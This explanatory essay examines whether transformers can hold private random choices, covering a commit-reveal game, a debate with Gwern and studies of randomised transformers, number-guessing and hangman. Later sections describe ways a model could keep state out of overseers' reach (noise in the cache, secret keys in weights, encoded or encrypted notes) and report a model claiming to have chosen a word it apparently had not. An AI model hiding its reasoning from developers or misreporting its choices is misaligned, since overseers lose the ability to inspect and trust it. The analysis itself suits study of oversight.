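
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i = z_i) = \frac{1}{2}$$

For example, A gets 3/4 when $x = 1001$ and $z = 1011$, but lower scores on other draws of $z$ offset this. B can't do better than 1/2 on average, because A can guarantee that much by writing random bits.

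If B always uses the same $z$ and A knows this, A writes $x = z$ and gets the full reward. If B announces a random $y$ without choosing $z$ first, it must then find a suitable $z$. It almost certainly fails, because $f$ is one-way, and A again gets the full reward.

The commenter who posed the game thought a recurrent network could play it well by storing $z$ in its hidden state, but a transformer could not. A transformer computes each bit from the history so far, and when it has to announce $z$, the history contains $y$ but not $z$.

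### Recomputing a random choice

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had argued that a transformer can recompute any hidden state from the history, asked where the recurrent network got its randomness. The game's proposer replied that either architecture could have a source of random bits. Gwern answered that the transformer could still rerun the recurrent network's calculation at every step, and that recurrent networks are usually deterministic anyway.

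Gwern is right about deterministic networks, but if the recurrent network drew $z$ at random, $z$ isn't a function of the history. A transformer that reran the calculation would draw a new $z$, which would almost certainly not fit the $y$ it had already output. The proposer pointed out that it would need exponentially many draws to find one that did. Gwern suggested that a network might learn to make many attempts internally, perhaps one in each attention head. This can't work for long strings. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so a million attempts per forward pass would succeed less than once in $10^{24}$ passes.

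By then the proposer had given up the claim that transformers lose this game. Soon after posing the game, they noticed that developers could place random bits in the transformer's input. These bits stay in the history, so the network can derive $z$ from them before announcing $y$ and derive the same $z$ again later. The method works for any recurrent network that uses random bits.

Gwern doubted that a network could be trained this way, because the gradients would stop at the random inputs. The proposer replied that reinforcement learning already works in random environments, and that the random bits can count as part of the environment. This answer seems right, since gradient descent needs to adjust only the weights, not the bits. The proposer again conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this respect.

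### A gap in the game

The game also has a gap that nobody in the exchange mentioned. A transformer with sampled output can match B's best result without any extra random bits. Its weights only need to store two strings, one all zeros and the other all ones, together with the value of $f$ for each. It announces one of the two values with equal probability, then looks at $y$ to see which string it has to give as $z$. If $x$ agrees with the string of zeros on a share $s$ of its bits, it agrees with the string of ones on a share $1-s$. A's expected reward is therefore

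$$\frac{s + (1-s)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The transformer makes one random choice, which appears in the visible text. Showing the choice does not put B at a disadvantage, because A has to write $x$ before seeing $y$.

With a small change to the rules, B does need private memory, or some other secret. Suppose A sees $y$ before writing $x$, and gets a reward only if $x$ equals $z$ exactly or if $f(z) \neq y$. Suppose also that $f$ never gives two inputs the same output. If B can compute $z$ from $y$ and its weights, then A can do the same if it knows the weights, and win every time. If B instead drew $z$ at random and kept it private, A would have to invert $f$.

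### Other ways to keep a secret

Under the changed rules, random bits in B's input help only if A can't read them. Two other fixes would work, though nobody in the exchange proposed them.

Developers could put a secret key in the weights, and B could compute $z$ from the key and something that changes from game to game, such as the number of the game. B could use a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones without the key. Such functions provably exist if one-way functions do, so the assumption that makes the game hard also makes this repair possible. B could then play deterministically and recompute $z$ whenever it needed to. However, anyone who extracted the key could work out every past and future $z$. Training would probably not find such a function by itself because, as with the hash game, an almost correct version would be useless.

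The other repair uses the cache. When a transformer generates text, the software normally saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a deterministic network this only saves time. But if the network adds random noise to its activations and the software saves the resulting keys and values, later tokens can read the noise through attention, and B can derive $z$ from it. If the software deletes the cache and rebuilds it from the text, the noise is different and B can no longer derive $z$.

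| Where B's secret is | Can developers recompute $z$ from the weights and the saved text? |
|---|---|
| Random bits in the input | yes, if the saved text includes them |
| Secret key in the weights | yes |
| Noise in the cache | no |
| Noise in a hidden state | no |

Determinism helps with oversight because, if a model does something alarming, developers can rerun it on the saved text and examine the same activations. They can't do this for a model that used private noise unless they also saved the noise or the activations.

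Access is also relevant to the remark that a recurrent network controls its memory while GPT-3 doesn't control its history. The concern with a text history is that a user or developer can delete the record of an earlier choice or insert a false one. To do the same to a hidden state, they would need access to the activations and some understanding of how the network represents the choice.

But a recurrent network doesn't fully control its hidden state either, since every new input changes it. A transformer also produces activations at earlier tokens that it can use at later ones, and users can't edit those directly. The remark therefore works better as a comparison of text with activations than of transformers with recurrent networks.

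### Training a transformer to use random bits

Four years after the exchange, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues showed in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) that gradient descent can train a transformer to use random inputs. They added a random seed to every token, so the network could base all its steps on the same random choice. This is very close to the repair the proposer had suggested.

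Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for using the seed. Training minimises the average loss, and the average over all seeds can't be lower than the loss with the best single seed, so a network that always behaved as if it had received that seed would do at least as well. Randomness also doesn't help a network that can already solve every case.

Randomness helps when the worst case matters, as in a memory task where the network can't store everything. Suppose it sees four items, can store only one, and then has to recall one of the four. If it always stores the first item, its error is 0 for a question about that item and 1 for a question about any other. If it uses the seed to choose an item at random, its expected error is 3/4 for every question. Averaged over the four questions, both methods have an error of 3/4. But an opponent who knows the method but not the seed can make the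 first method fail every time by never asking about the first item.

Finding the worst input for a network is often difficult, so von Oswald and colleagues trained on a compromise between the average and the worst case. For $n$ inputs, the network minimises

$$\left(\frac{\ell_1^{\,q} + \ell_2^{\,q} + \dots + \ell_n^{\,q}}{n}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell_1$ is the loss on the first input, averaged over several seeds, $\ell_2$ is the same for the second input, and so on. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the inputs on which the network does badly. For the example with four items, the results are:

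| | Always stores the first item | Stores a random item |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$ (ordinary average) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $q = 2$ | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| $q \to \infty$ (worst case) | 1 | 0.75 |

The researchers tested this objective on recall, graph colouring and agents exploring a grid. In the recall task, a transformer with a fixed seed always failed on some inputs, while the randomised one had some chance of success on every input. On long sequences, the fixed-seed transformer's success rate on the worst inputs fell to zero.

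Von Oswald and colleagues also ran the randomised transformer with many seeds and took a majority vote, which raised recall to almost 100% even on the worst inputs. The vote helps because different seeds make the network store different items. If each run has a 1/4 chance of storing the right item, the chance that 20 runs all miss it is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The correct answer then wins as long as the runs that missed it don't give the same wrong answer. Each run also has its own memory, so 20 runs can store far more than a single run of the fixed-seed model. Repeating the fixed-seed model would not help because it would store the same items every time.

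These experiments confirm that a transformer can learn a randomised procedure, but the recall procedure isn't search, since choosing at random what to store involves no comparison. They also give little reason to expect ordinary language models to learn to use random bits in their input, because pretraining minimises an average loss. Training against opponents that adapt to the model would give it more incentive to do so.

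### Thinking of a number

Guessing games with a secret number or word test whether a model can retain a choice without writing it down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried this with 17 language models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that was the same in every trial, they asked whether the number was a particular one, such as 7. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers.

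If a model picks a number before it sees the question, and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers must add up to about 1. For example, a model that picks 7 in 60% of trials and 3 in the rest would have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Seven of the models never answered yes, so their shares added up to 0. The sums varied widely among reasoning models, with 0.005 for QwQ-32B, 0.03 for o4-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

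A few models had sums close to 1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

A sum far from 1 is good evidence that a model had not honestly fixed a number in advance. But a sum of 1 would not show that the model had private memory, because a model that always picks 7 can work out that choice again from the prompt in every trial and score exactly 1. When the researchers made sampling from the same GPT-4o model less random, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and its sum was 0.985.

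Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to a fundamental limit of the architecture, which seems too strong. A deterministic transformer could compute a number while it processes the acknowledgement, and later tokens could read that number from the earlier activations. It would compute the same number in every identical conversation, but it would have a definite number throughout. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it has a rhyme word active before writing the line that leads to it. The failures are better evidence about what training has taught these models than about what the architecture allows. The architecture does rule out a number that varies randomly between identical conversations but stays fixed within each one, unless the model has extra random bits or writes the number down.

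In a longer game, the models had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. A model failed when no object on a list of 60 could fit all its answers, for example because it had claimed that its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini lasted 41 questions on average and contradicted itself in all 200 trials. GPT-4o avoided a contradiction in 13.5% of trials. The researchers then gave GPT-4o extra information:

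| Extra information | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, repeated at every question | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is keeping the object in memory. The table only partly supports this. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials when given both the object and the rankings, so many of its failures must have come from poor comparisons.

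Consistent answers also wouldn't show that a model had chosen an object. It could make sure that at least one object still fitted all its answers, without ever choosing one. A dishonest human host can play hangman this way. If no two inputs of $f$ share an output, Player B can't delay the choice like this, because announcing $y$ commits B to a single $z$.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a game in which the model had apparently not chosen a word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had thought of a seven-letter word and confirmed that it contained an A. When the user paused the game and asked the model to be honest, it said that it had no specific word stored and was making up the pattern as it went along. This answer fits the other results, but a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence about its activations. Researchers could instead return to the same point in the game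 many times and ask for the word. If the model named a different word each time, it could hardly have settled on one.

### Secret notes in text

A model can host such a game simply by writing "the word is lantern" in hidden reasoning text and consulting this note on every later turn. If the model sampled the word, the note holds a random choice that the player can't recover, so it serves as memory that is private from the player, though developers can still read it.

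The note has to exist before the questions start, and the software has to keep it. If the model reasons only after the player asks "Is it 7?", its choice of number may depend on the question. If the software deletes the reasoning after each turn, the model has no record of the number it chose.

*The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, a page of prompting advice, describes a method for models without hidden text. The player asks the model to think of something and write it into the conversation as a string of numbers. The player can't read the word at a glance, but the model can decode it on later turns. Because the code is simple, a player who makes the effort can decode it too.

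If a model encrypted its notes with a secret key in its weights, anyone could see the notes, but only someone who could extract or use the key could read them. Developers who hold the weights might in principle be able to do so, but they would first have to notice that the text contained a code.
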